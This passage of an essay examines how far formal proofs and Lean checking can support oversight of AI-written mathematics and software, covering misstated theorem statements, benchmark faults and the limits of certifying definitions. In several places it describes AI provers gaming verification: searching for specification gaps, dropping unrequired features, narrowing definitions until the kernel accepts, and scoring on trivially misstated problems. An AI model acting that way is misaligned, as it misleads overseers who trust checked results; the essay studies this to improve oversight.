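The proved parts of these systems held up well. Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in the proved protocols and found none. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four established distributed systems without such proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users, but the difference in protocol bugs is hard to dismiss. Compilers show a similar pattern. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, of which 11 were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Kirancodes notes that none of those 11 bugs were in CompCert's verified optimization passes.

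The lean-zip search adds less to this record than one might expect from 105 million runs, because it looked mainly for crashes and memory errors. The Lean programming language largely prevents these even without proofs, and the unproved archive code had no memory errors of its own.

If the remaining errors are concentrated at the edges of the proved part, people at least know where to look. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools in the 2017 study typically came to a few hundred lines, and the testing kit that Fonseca and colleagues built for them detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One of its tools disables parts of the program at random and checks whether the result still passes verification. If it does, the specification is missing a requirement. For three IronFleet functions, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover that the server could stop recognizing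 duplicates. De Moura expects fewer errors where components meet once each has been proved against a shared specification. WPA2 had no such specification, and whoever wrote one would have had to think of including key installation.

There is reason to expect a worse record when the prover is an untrusted AI. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy, because a verified component fails only if the programmers make a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a gap in the same place. Programmers who want their system to work rarely hit such a gap by accident, but a model rewarded only for passing verification could find one by searching for it. Neither of the two specification bugs of 2017 had caused a wrong result in the existing servers, and IronFleet's handled duplicates properly because its programmers had built in that feature even though the specification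 didn't require it. An AI that left the feature out to save work would have passed the same check.

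## How hard is it to tell what an AI's formal theorem says?

In 2026 AI systems proved famous theorems in Lean, with proofs so long that nobody will read them. People who trust Lean's kernel can skip the proof, but they still have to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. Mathematics is a favorable place to test how well people do this, because mathematicians mostly agree on what their theorems mean. By contrast, IronFleet's developers and the researchers who examined their system couldn't agree on what its main guarantee required.

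Even a very short statement can mislead. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In the post on AI-written Lean code for Xena Project, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version. The first line names the theorem, and the second is

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement should have required a, b and c to be positive.

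Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot the mistake. If they missed it, a prover would waste time trying to prove the statement, but no one would be led to believe something false, because a false statement has no proof.

### From two lines to thousands

Other statements take far more reading. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet contain, such as the cycle class map. One proposed Lean statement of it therefore needs more than 10,000 lines of new code just to express the question.

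The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all. The list consists of 18 infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no family. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents wrote a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

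The list fits in a paragraph of English, but in Lean every name on it needs a definition. The formal statement's file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. By Buzzard's count, about 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that matter, or roughly one line to read for every 7,700 lines of proof. But those 5,600 lines are specialized, and few people know both Lean and the sporadic groups well enough to judge them. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully, and he regarded the successful proof as by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

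A month before Axiom's announcement, *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) separately constructed 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proved how many elements each has. These constructions could be used to cross-check Tau Ceti's definitions of those 15 groups, which don't include the Monster, the largest sporadic group.

How much someone must read to check what a theorem says depends more on its subject than on how hard it is to prove. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests AI on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, describes the risk of misstating them as relatively low. These conjectures mostly involve integers and elementary operations, whereas others depend on long chains of Mathlib definitions. But the Fermat example uses only integers and elementary operations too, so a short statement can still be wrong.

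### How often people misstate a problem

The most detailed record of such mistakes comes from Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, which includes 1,642 open problems. People wrote the early entries by hand, but most of the recent contributors use AI tools. Human reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper describing the collection, classifies the 291 misstatements that contributors have found and fixed.

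| Cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Lean version misrepresents the source | 140 | It leaves out a condition |
| Lean's numbers or operations behave unexpectedly | 103 | It forgets that 0 is a natural number |
| The source relies on an unstated convention | 23 | A question concerns only large enough numbers |
| The wording changed as people repeated the problem | 15 | "At most" became "equal to" |
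| The translator misread Lean's syntax | 9 | Brackets are in the wrong place |
| The source itself contains a mathematical error | 1 | The literal question is trivial |

Lean's conventions caused about a third of the mistakes. For example, one contributor defined what it means for a polynomial to have only odd coefficients, as 3x² + x + 5 does. Lean also gives this polynomial a coefficient of 0 for x³ and every higher power. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. Arithmetic has similar traps, because Lean's operations must return a value for every input. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 and 2 / 0 both equal 0. A mathematician who doesn't know these conventions may see nothing wrong with a statement that overlooks them.

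In 39 cases the mistake began in the source. To find such mistakes, a reader has to know Lean and also what the mathematicians had in mind, which they sometimes hadn't fully worked out themselves. Repeated attempts to formalize one of the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed showed that it needed several extra conditions, and the website that catalogs his problems now gives a more careful version.

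The 291 corrections cover only mistakes already found. The best figure for how many remain comes from an audit of 100 statements sampled at random from the part of the collection that excludes open problems. At least 14 did not match their sources, even though the collection requires expert review. The rate may be higher among difficult statements, since half of the 100 were supporting statements, mostly simple checks on definitions. Of the 14, seven differed slightly from the intended problem but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

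Older collections did worse. For years, researchers have tested AI provers on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems, many from mathematics competitions, each written in both English and Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the two versions differed for more than half of the problems, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 of the Lean statements were unprovable, but many of the other faulty ones were easier than the original problem, for instance because they included the answer that competitors had to find.

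These simplifications can make an AI look much better than it is. In one test, Ospanov and colleagues had one AI system translate the English competition problems into Lean and another prove them. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but the score fell to 49.2% when the researchers gave no credit for proving greatly simplified versions.

Software can find some faults in formal statements without interpreting the mathematics. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems counting duplicates. The checks confirmed 398 faults. Half came from one benchmark that declared its problems as axioms instead of theorems to be proved. For another 79, the software found a counterexample to the statement. The total of 398 is a lower limit, because a statement can be provable and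 pass these checks but still express the wrong problem.

### Problems that are easy only because of a mistake

For oversight, whether a mistake makes a statement too hard or too easy matters more than the total number of mistakes. A statement that is false or too hard makes a prover look weaker than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems that were unprovable as written, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because the prover succeeds and people may believe it has answered the question they meant to ask.

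Mistakes about zero can also make a theorem vacuous. One benchmark problem involved the smallest period of a word, meaning the shortest distance after which its letters repeat. The translator expressed "smallest" by requiring that no smaller natural number be a period. In the Lean version, 0 was automatically a period of every word, so nothing could meet the requirement. The prover could therefore finish the proof without doing any of the intended mathematics.

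Erdős Problem 728 was too easy as worded, even before anyone translated it into formal language. Roughly, the problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than a chosen multiple of log n. (The expression n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.) If a and b both equal n, the two products are identical, and a + b exceeds n by n, which for large n is far more than any fixed multiple of log n. Erdős presumably wanted an excess not much larger than log n, but the source omitted that upper limit. The corrected version in DeepMind's collection includes it.

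Experts may disagree about whether a misstatement spoiled a result. In 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the result as a warning, because the formulation was weaker than Erdős had intended and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* lists the result among the collection's successes and mentions only that the Lean statement had contained an unintended extra assumption, which the proof didn't need. Both accounts can be right if the question was already too weak before it was translated into Lean.

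Faulty statements are also overrepresented among the problems that provers solve. Suppose that 3 of 100 open problems are misstated in a way that makes them trivial, and that a prover can solve 2 of the other 97. It will report five solutions, three of which answer the wrong question. DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof on the whole collection, and people who inspect the results mainly find misstatements. The collection's rules therefore require someone to reread the statement whenever a prover settles an open problem. The share of false successes should shrink as provers solve more of the genuine problems, but the results will still include a few misstated ones.

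### When the Lean code leaves out the main theorem

A formal theorem can be correct without being the one readers care about. According to the Xena Project, OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself, but it is not the full conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the full conjecture.

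OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The company had released the code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations were unfinished. To find this out, somebody had to open each file and compare its main statement with the paper's, but didn't need to know how the proofs work. The comparison is a small job for each theorem, but it adds up to considerable work over 290 of them.

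### Two kinds of faithfulness in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that, under a suitable outside force, a flow that starts smooth can break down in finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The official description of the problem gives four alternative statements, and OpenAI proved two of them.

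The Lean statement is unusually trustworthy because OpenAI didn't write it, and so the prover couldn't adjust it to suit the proof. OpenAI took the statement from DeepMind's collection, where it had been available before the proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI changed only technical matters such as notation and imports.

OpenAI also published a conventional paper and described the Lean code as a formalization of the paper's results. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but argue that it doesn't show the written proof is correct, because the code proves some of the steps in a different form. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

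Their clearest example is a lemma about functions of two variables that repeat in both directions. Let F be such a function with an average value of zero, and let G be the function of the same kind whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of G. The paper's version requires a bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version requires a bound on the first m + 5.

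The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. One can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers. The paper's argument has three steps:

1. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most a constant times (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4).
2. Going from F to G can enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by another (1 + |k|)ᵐ.
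3. This leaves (1 + |k|) to the power −3. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the power is below −2, so the total is bounded.

The Lean proof uses a power of −4 in the last step, which also gives a finite sum but requires one more derivative. Both versions of the lemma can be true, and the Lean version was enough to complete the theorem. But only the paper's argument supports the version with four derivatives.

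A second example is a bound on the effect of pressure in the fluid. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply the velocity changes from place to place. The Lean proof uses different inequalities and avoids a standard theorem that the paper cites. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because its bound holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at "almost every" moment, a technical term that allows negligible exceptions.

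Bastounis and colleagues explain how such differences arise. The AI keeps revising its Lean code, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts the result. Nothing in this process rewards it for keeping the original argument. They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The claim is true and Lean confirmed it, but the proof that the user had supplied was still wrong. (They also prove that no program can settle every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but these examples don't depend on that result.)

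People who formalize by hand also change arguments. In *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026), a mathematician working on formalizing a famous proof about packing spheres describes replacing one highly technical part with a more direct argument, because the original would have taken too long to formalize. So a difference between the paper and the code doesn't imply a fault in either, but readers may not know about it. Axiom's project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, is more helpful. In it, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues point out where they found an issue in a published argument and refer readers to a paper on the alternative route they took.

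People can trust that OpenAI's theorem is true as long as its formal statement is faithful. The differences in the lemmas don't undermine that trust, since the kernel checked the lemmas that the Lean proof uses. To learn from the proof, people also need the written account to be correct, which they have to check separately. Mathematicians usually want to do both. They hope the methods behind a major proof will help with other problems, and a paper with a wrong lemma could mislead them for years.

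This is harder when a formal proof appears before a readable explanation. Lance Fortnow remarked in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing such an explanation. People then have good reason to believe a result before they can learn much from it. The same gap could appear when an AI proves that a design is safe and adds an explanation in English. Engineers could rely on the proved property, but if they changed the design based on the explanation, they would be relying on something no verifier had checked.

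Intermediate statements also matter for trust once other people build on them. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a library of 45,000 Lean declarations. Such a library is useful only if its definitions and theorems mean the same as those in the books. Lean users soon began comparing them with the originals. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but a reader quoted by Bastounis and colleagues could not find any that were formalized accurately.

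## Why can a proof checker not certify a definition?

Readers had to compare Meta's Lean library with the textbooks by eye, because Lean's kernel can't read a textbook. A better kernel wouldn't help. A kernel works out how formal objects relate to one another, and what an author meant isn't a formal object. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, develop this into an argument that they credit to the philosopher James Fetzer, who made it about computer programs in 1988:

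1. A proof checker can establish relations only between formal objects, such as a program and its specification.
2. What people mean by a question or a requirement is not a formal object. They convey it through conversation, examples and habits of use.
3. To prove that a formal statement S expresses this meaning, somebody would first have to write the meaning down formally, as S′, and then prove that S and S′ agree.
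4. That leaves open whether S′ expresses the meaning, which is the same problem again.

Adding a third statement would only create another one to check. At some point, somebody has to judge, without a proof, whether a formal statement expresses what people meant.

Suppose S defines the greatest common divisor of two integers as the largest integer that divides both, while S′ defines it as a common divisor that every other common divisor divides. With a proof assistant, a programmer can prove exactly where the two definitions differ. For 36 and 84, S allows only 12, but S′ also allows −12. For 0 and 0, S gives no answer, because every integer divides 0 and there is no largest integer, but S′ gives 0. The programmer cannot learn from these proofs which definition the users want.

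People made this argument long before AI could write proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, pointed out that requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so the step between them must be informal too. Joshua Turner went further in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters about the paper. He argued that a verifier could show only that one encoding of a specification does the same thing as another, not that either does what the customer had in mind. Turner concluded that automatic verifiers would end up as a historical curiosity, but they have turned out to be useful despite the limit he correctly identified.

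### How far the argument reaches

Sometimes what people want is already a formal statement. For example, lean-zip's developers wanted a faster version that behaves exactly like the slower one. A proof can show that the two versions behave identically, but not that the slower one was what users needed.

People can also agree on a formal statement before anyone tries to prove it, as they had with Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone still has to judge whether the statement means what was intended. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, therefore links to machine checks and to a prose explanation of why the proof's five Lean theorems express the hypothesis and its generalization.

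Kallel and El Louadi go further and conclude that machines can't check faithfulness even in principle. They note that researchers can score AI translations only against informal and formal statements that people have already matched, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the AI will translate a new question faithfully. But human experts' past successes don't guarantee that their next judgment will be right either. The regress rules out a proof of faithfulness by either people or machines, but it leaves open whether an AI could judge faithfulness from evidence, as people do, and sometimes do it better. If the people who set a task disagree with an AI about what they wanted, they are still usually the better authority, at least once they have understood the alternatives.

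People who misjudge what a proof checker can certify can also waste effort on questions that its kernel has already settled. In August 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Critics said the groups in the counterexample lacked a property that the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that nobody can settle this by reading the formal statement alone, but they also report that the statement requires the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean's kernel had already confirmed that the groups have the property, and readers needed to examine only the definitions.

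One of those definitions may cover fewer spaces than the usual one, because it considers only spaces in the same "universe" as the group. Universes are the levels into which Lean sorts its types. A proof could help here too. Somebody could write the broader definition in Lean and try to prove that the two agree. If the proof succeeded, an expert would only have to judge whether the broader definition is what Connes meant.

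### Evidence that falls short of proof

The standard example of a definition that people trust without proof comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to define exactly what someone can calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on rules for rewriting formulas. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Kurt Gödel proposed a third definition based on systems of equations. Exactly the same functions turned out to be computable under all three definitions.

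According to the *Church–Turing thesis*, these are also the functions that people would informally call computable. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) calls this a philosophical claim and knows of no serious counterexample. Some writers have imagined a computer that falls into a black hole and finishes its nth step in 2⁻ⁿ seconds, so it completes infinitely many steps in finite time. Nesterov doubts that anybody considers this physically feasible.

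The equivalence proofs can't establish the thesis, since all three definitions might leave out the same thing. They are still good evidence for it, because people who pictured computation very differently arrived at the same functions. Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory, but Turing's convinced him, because Turing had analyzed what a person does when computing with pencil and paper. Gödel could then accept Church's definition too, because it had been proved equivalent to Turing's.

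This kind of evidence depends on the definitions being written independently. De Millo and colleagues warn that proving a program meets its specification has value only if people derived the program and the specification separately. They observe that in practice, developers change each after looking at the other. Two equivalent definitions from the same AI model could likewise contain the same misunderstanding.

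People can also test a definition by its consequences. The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales's team finished a formal proof of it in 2014. As Kallel and El Louadi describe the formal statement, the density within a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where the number c may depend on the packing. Scharf objected in 2017 that a single c should work for every packing.

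For any one packing, c/r shrinks toward zero as r grows, so both versions imply that the packing's overall density is at most π/√18. The weaker version is enough if that is all people want to know. The version with a single c also guarantees that the bound approaches π/√18 at the same rate for every packing. A proof assistant can confirm these implications, which makes the choice much clearer, but mathematicians still have to decide which statement counts as the conjecture.

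### When there is no exact meaning to match

The regress argument treats the meaning as something definite that a formal statement either captures or misses. Often it isn't. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. Since the old concept is vague, he argued, it makes little sense to ask whether the new one is correct. People should ask how satisfactory it is, and he gave four criteria:

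- **Similarity:** in most cases, people can use the new concept where they used the old one.
- **Exactness:** clear rules govern its use.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads to many general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Carnap's example was the word "fish". Whales once counted as fish, but zoologists found that they could say much more about a group that excluded whales. The new concept was better, even though it differed from the old one. Nobody could have derived this choice from what people had previously meant by "fish".

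Mathematicians often discover the right definition only while trying to prove something. Imre Lakatos made this case in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) using Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against AI-written proofs, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) recall two exceptions. A picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians then argued over whether these shapes were polyhedra.

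Lakatos builds his account on a proof by Cauchy from the early nineteenth century:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. Only F has changed, by one, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which cancel out.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, and these cancel out as well.
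4. The last triangle has three corners, three edges and one face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The picture frame and the hollow cube both fail at the proof's first step, because what remains of their surfaces will not stretch flat. This suggests a new definition that covers only the solids for which that step works. Almost nobody would have thought of this definition without seeing the proof.

Mathematicians could also repair the theorem by keeping the picture frame and changing the formula to V − E + F = 2 − 2h, where h is the number of holes through the surface. The frame has one hole, so the formula correctly gives 0. Lean would accept a proof of either theorem, so its acceptance doesn't show whether to narrow the definition or broaden the formula.

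The attempt to prove the formula exposed the bad definition, although DeMillo and Lipton use this history to cast doubt on formal proof. A proof assistant would have exposed the problem sooner by rejecting any proof that covered the hollow cube, but someone still has to learn where the proof failed. If an AI narrows a definition until the kernel accepts the result, people may never find out that there was a choice of definition.

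### How cryptographers came to define secrecy

Cryptographers have revised their definitions several times within living memory, and often recorded why. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) recounts much of this history. Before 1982, people designed encryption schemes, others tried to break them, and a scheme was considered good if clever people had failed to recover the messages.

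One problem with this standard became apparent in a card game. In 1979 Shamir, Rivest and Adleman proposed a way to play poker over the telephone. A player encrypts a card with the number x by raising x to a secret power k and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime p. Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper on social processes, noticed that this leaks information. With the toy values p = 11 and k = 3, card 2 becomes 8, and card 3 becomes 27, which leaves 5. A square that isn't a multiple of 11 leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9 when divided by 11. Since k is always odd in this scheme, encryption turns squares into squares and non-squares into non-squares. A player who sees 8 can't recover the card, but knows that it isn't 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9.

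Encrypting the same card twice with the same key also gives the same number, so an eavesdropper can tell when two messages are equal. A definition of security that requires only that the message cannot be recovered allows both leaks.

In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter definition, *semantic security*. Roughly, anything that an efficient attacker can work out about a message from its encrypted form, the attacker could have worked out without it. They proved this equivalent to other definitions that looked very different, Rogaway writes. One of them is a game. The attacker picks two messages of the same length, a referee encrypts one of them, and the attacker guesses which. The attacker's advantage is

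Pr[guesses "second" when it was the second] − Pr[guesses "second" when it was the first].

The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so if the same message always gives the same ciphertext, the attacker can encrypt both messages, see which result matches the ciphertext it was given, and win every time, for an advantage of 1. A secure public-key scheme therefore has to use randomness, which also hides whether two ciphertexts contain the same message.

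Goldwasser and Micali supplied a scheme that meets their definition, assuming that a certain problem about squares is hard. It encrypts one bit b, a 0 or a 1, at a time. The public key consists of a large number N and a number y that is not a square in arithmetic modulo N. The sender picks a random r and sends

c = yᵇ · r² modulo N.

An encrypted 0 is a square and an encrypted 1 is not, but only someone who knows the prime factors of N can easily tell which is which.

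Suppose an attacker intercepts c and multiplies it by y. If b was 0, the result is y·r², which is an encrypted 1. If b was 1, the result is y²·r², the square of y·r, which is an encrypted 0. The attacker has flipped the bit without knowing it, which would be disastrous if the bit were a vote. If the attacker can also get the recipient to decrypt the altered message and reveal the answer, the attacker learns the original bit. The scheme is semantically secure, but that definition only covers attackers who can't get anything decrypted.

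Theorists closed this gap before most practitioners saw a need to. In 1990 Naor and Yung studied security against *chosen-ciphertext attacks*, in which an attacker can have other messages decrypted before seeing the target. A year later, Rackoff and Simon let the attacker keep doing this after seeing the target, with any message except the target itself. Allowing this may have seemed excessive until 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were partly decrypting messages for attackers. The servers returned an error whenever a decrypted message had the wrong format, and about a million such replies could be enough to recover the secret key of a recorded session.

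Until about 2000, cryptographers also lacked a definition for keeping a message private and proving who sent it at the same time. They had a separate definition for each goal, and people who wanted both combined the two methods. Some combinations fail, as WPA2's separately proved parts did. Rogaway thinks the combined goal was defined so late because nobody had noticed that there was anything to define. Even after it was defined, the US National Security Agency released a scheme for it that Rogaway broke in less than a day. He credits the definition for this, because it spelled out what an attacker had to achieve.

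Definitions can also contain plain mistakes. Bellare and Rogaway's definition of security for key-distribution protocols originally required the attacker's last move to be its attempt to recognize a key. Rackoff found a protocol that met this definition but whose keys were unsafe in some applications. Bellare and Rogaway fixed the definition by dropping the requirement. In Rogaway's experience, first attempts at complex definitions usually have flaws.

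Rogaway judges definitions by their usefulness as well as their realism. The usual definition for block ciphers, which are components of many encryption schemes, assumes that an attacker can encrypt any data at will, though real attackers rarely can. He defends it because good ciphers seem to meet it and designers can prove useful theorems from it. In Carnap's terms, the definition gives up some similarity for fruitfulness. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) says that people invent definitions rather than discover them.

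He thinks the best test of a definition is whether people go on to use it and find interesting things with it. That is reassuring for a definition that has been used for decades, but someone specifying a new task for an AI needs the definition before anyone has used it.

### The dispute over whether formal proof is worth having

De Millo and colleagues also argued in 1979 that a proof alone doesn't make a theorem believable. Mathematicians believe a theorem after others have read it, retold it, generalized it and used it. Nobody would do this with a long and tedious proof that a program is correct, so such a proof could not earn the same confidence. They added that specifications for real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves and change daily or hourly. The payroll of the French national railroad, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates.

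They also wrongly predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real program. Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, cited verified compilers and verified parts of operating systems. Engineers succeeded partly because a machine can check a proof that nobody wants to read.

In November 2026, with Perlis no longer alive, DeMillo and Lipton restated the case in response to OpenAI's 722 papers. Their three objections concern specification, regress and utility.

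They argue that a formal version of an open problem is delicate software, so an AI can perfectly prove the wrong statement. The misstated problems in DeepMind's collection support this. But they also expect that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, although Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that same month.

DeMillo and Lipton's *regress* concerns the checker, not the definition. To trust a Lean proof, people have to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton cite the Collatz "disproof" and blame blind spots shared by Lean's kernel and nanoda, but the two programs had different errors. Adding kernels and tests reduces doubt about the checker, but not doubt about a definition.

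Under *utility*, they ask what use an unreadable proof would be even if everything else were perfect, and answer that it conveys a single bit, verified or not. That is a serious loss to mathematicians, who read proofs for ideas, but an engineer who needs to know that a program can't corrupt its memory may want only that bit. Lakatos's history suggests a better reason to worry about unread proofs. Mathematicians improved the definition of a polyhedron by examining where proofs broke down. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic, and accepts Lean as a mechanized skeptic, but not as a replacement for people who question a claim until they understand it.

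Defenders of formal proof have mostly conceded that part of a correctness proof is informal. Asperti and colleagues quote a 1979 reply by Maurer, who divided such a proof into a formal part, showing that the program meets its specification, and an informal part, showing that the specification meets the user's expectations. He considered neither valid without the other. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), his reply to De Millo and colleagues, Leslie Lamport refused to let anything like a general election decide whether a theorem is correct. In a later note on the letter, he credited them with excellent observations but thought they had drawn some wrong conclusions and argued against only the most naive advocates of verification.

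Recent defenders divide the work in the same way. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that as AI arguments outgrow expert review, Lean becomes more valuable because people only have to check that the statement is the one they meant. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) likewise relies on a checker to reject bad proofs from an AI, and calls for special care before letting an AI write the specification too. The effort of producing checked proofs is less of an objection than it was. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) offers case studies in which it was feasible for authors to include checked proofs with their theorems.

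The two camps agree that no checker can certify a definition, but they disagree about how much it helps to have only the definition left to judge. In the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, Kallel and El Louadi found 379 times as much proof as statement. Checking only the statements therefore saves a great deal of reading, but the saving is worthless if no qualified expert reads them. This favors the defenders wherever experts already share a definition, though De Millo and Lipton's worries carry more weight for new kinds of task.

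### Has AI introduced definitions that people use?

An AI that can prove theorems may not be good at inventing concepts, and mathematicians have tended to reward proving theorems. *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010), a post on Lipton's blog, doubts that a leading conference would accept a paper containing only a new definition. But Goldwasser and Micali won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, mostly for the right definition of security, as *Psst—It's The Definition* points out. A good definition can also make the theorem easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that his second-best result needed only a few pages once the preliminaries were right.

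AI systems have written many definitions. OpenAI's August results contain 218 of their own, but many of these restate established notions, such as the problem class NP. In May 2026, five mathematicians explained an OpenAI model's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture and traced its crucial ideas to earlier work by other mathematicians. The model had combined existing concepts in a way that experts had missed, which is a considerable achievement but different from inventing a new concept.

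The closest a controlled test has come to producing a new concept is a rediscovery. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that started from data and elementary knowledge and arrived, within limits, at the idea of homology, a general way of counting holes in shapes. The researchers already knew that homology was worth finding. Somebody would have to recognize the value of a new concept without that knowledge, and the paper calls mathematical interest very hard to spot and impossible to define.

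*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) proposes ways for machines to form concepts. For instance, a program could extract and name a hypothesis that keeps appearing in different proofs. The essay also suggests that machines will probably rely less on concepts than people do, since people need them to compensate for slow computation. If that is right, AI may prove a great deal without producing definitions that people would want to adopt.

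Nobody yet has a good way to measure whether AI can produce useful definitions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI on unpublished problems from working mathematicians, has no concrete proposal for an experiment on useful definitions and frameworks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) still describes the autonomous discovery of new concepts as a hope. No well-documented case exists yet of mathematicians adopting a definition that an AI introduced. This is weak evidence that AI can't produce useful definitions, because adoption usually takes years and the strongest systems are only months old.

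The Riemann proof may provide an early test. Its final theorems depend on nearly 1.5 million definitions, lemmas and other declarations, all of which Lean's kernel had to check. Mathematicians are now working through the argument and may find some of its internal concepts worth keeping. In a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein instead tries to restate the argument in the classical terms that number theorists already use.

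## Is writing the verifier as hard as doing the work?

No proof can certify a definition, so people have to judge it themselves. Proof-based oversight saves effort only if this is easier than the work it replaces. Such oversight requires people to write a specification, validate it, and understand the field well enough to do either.

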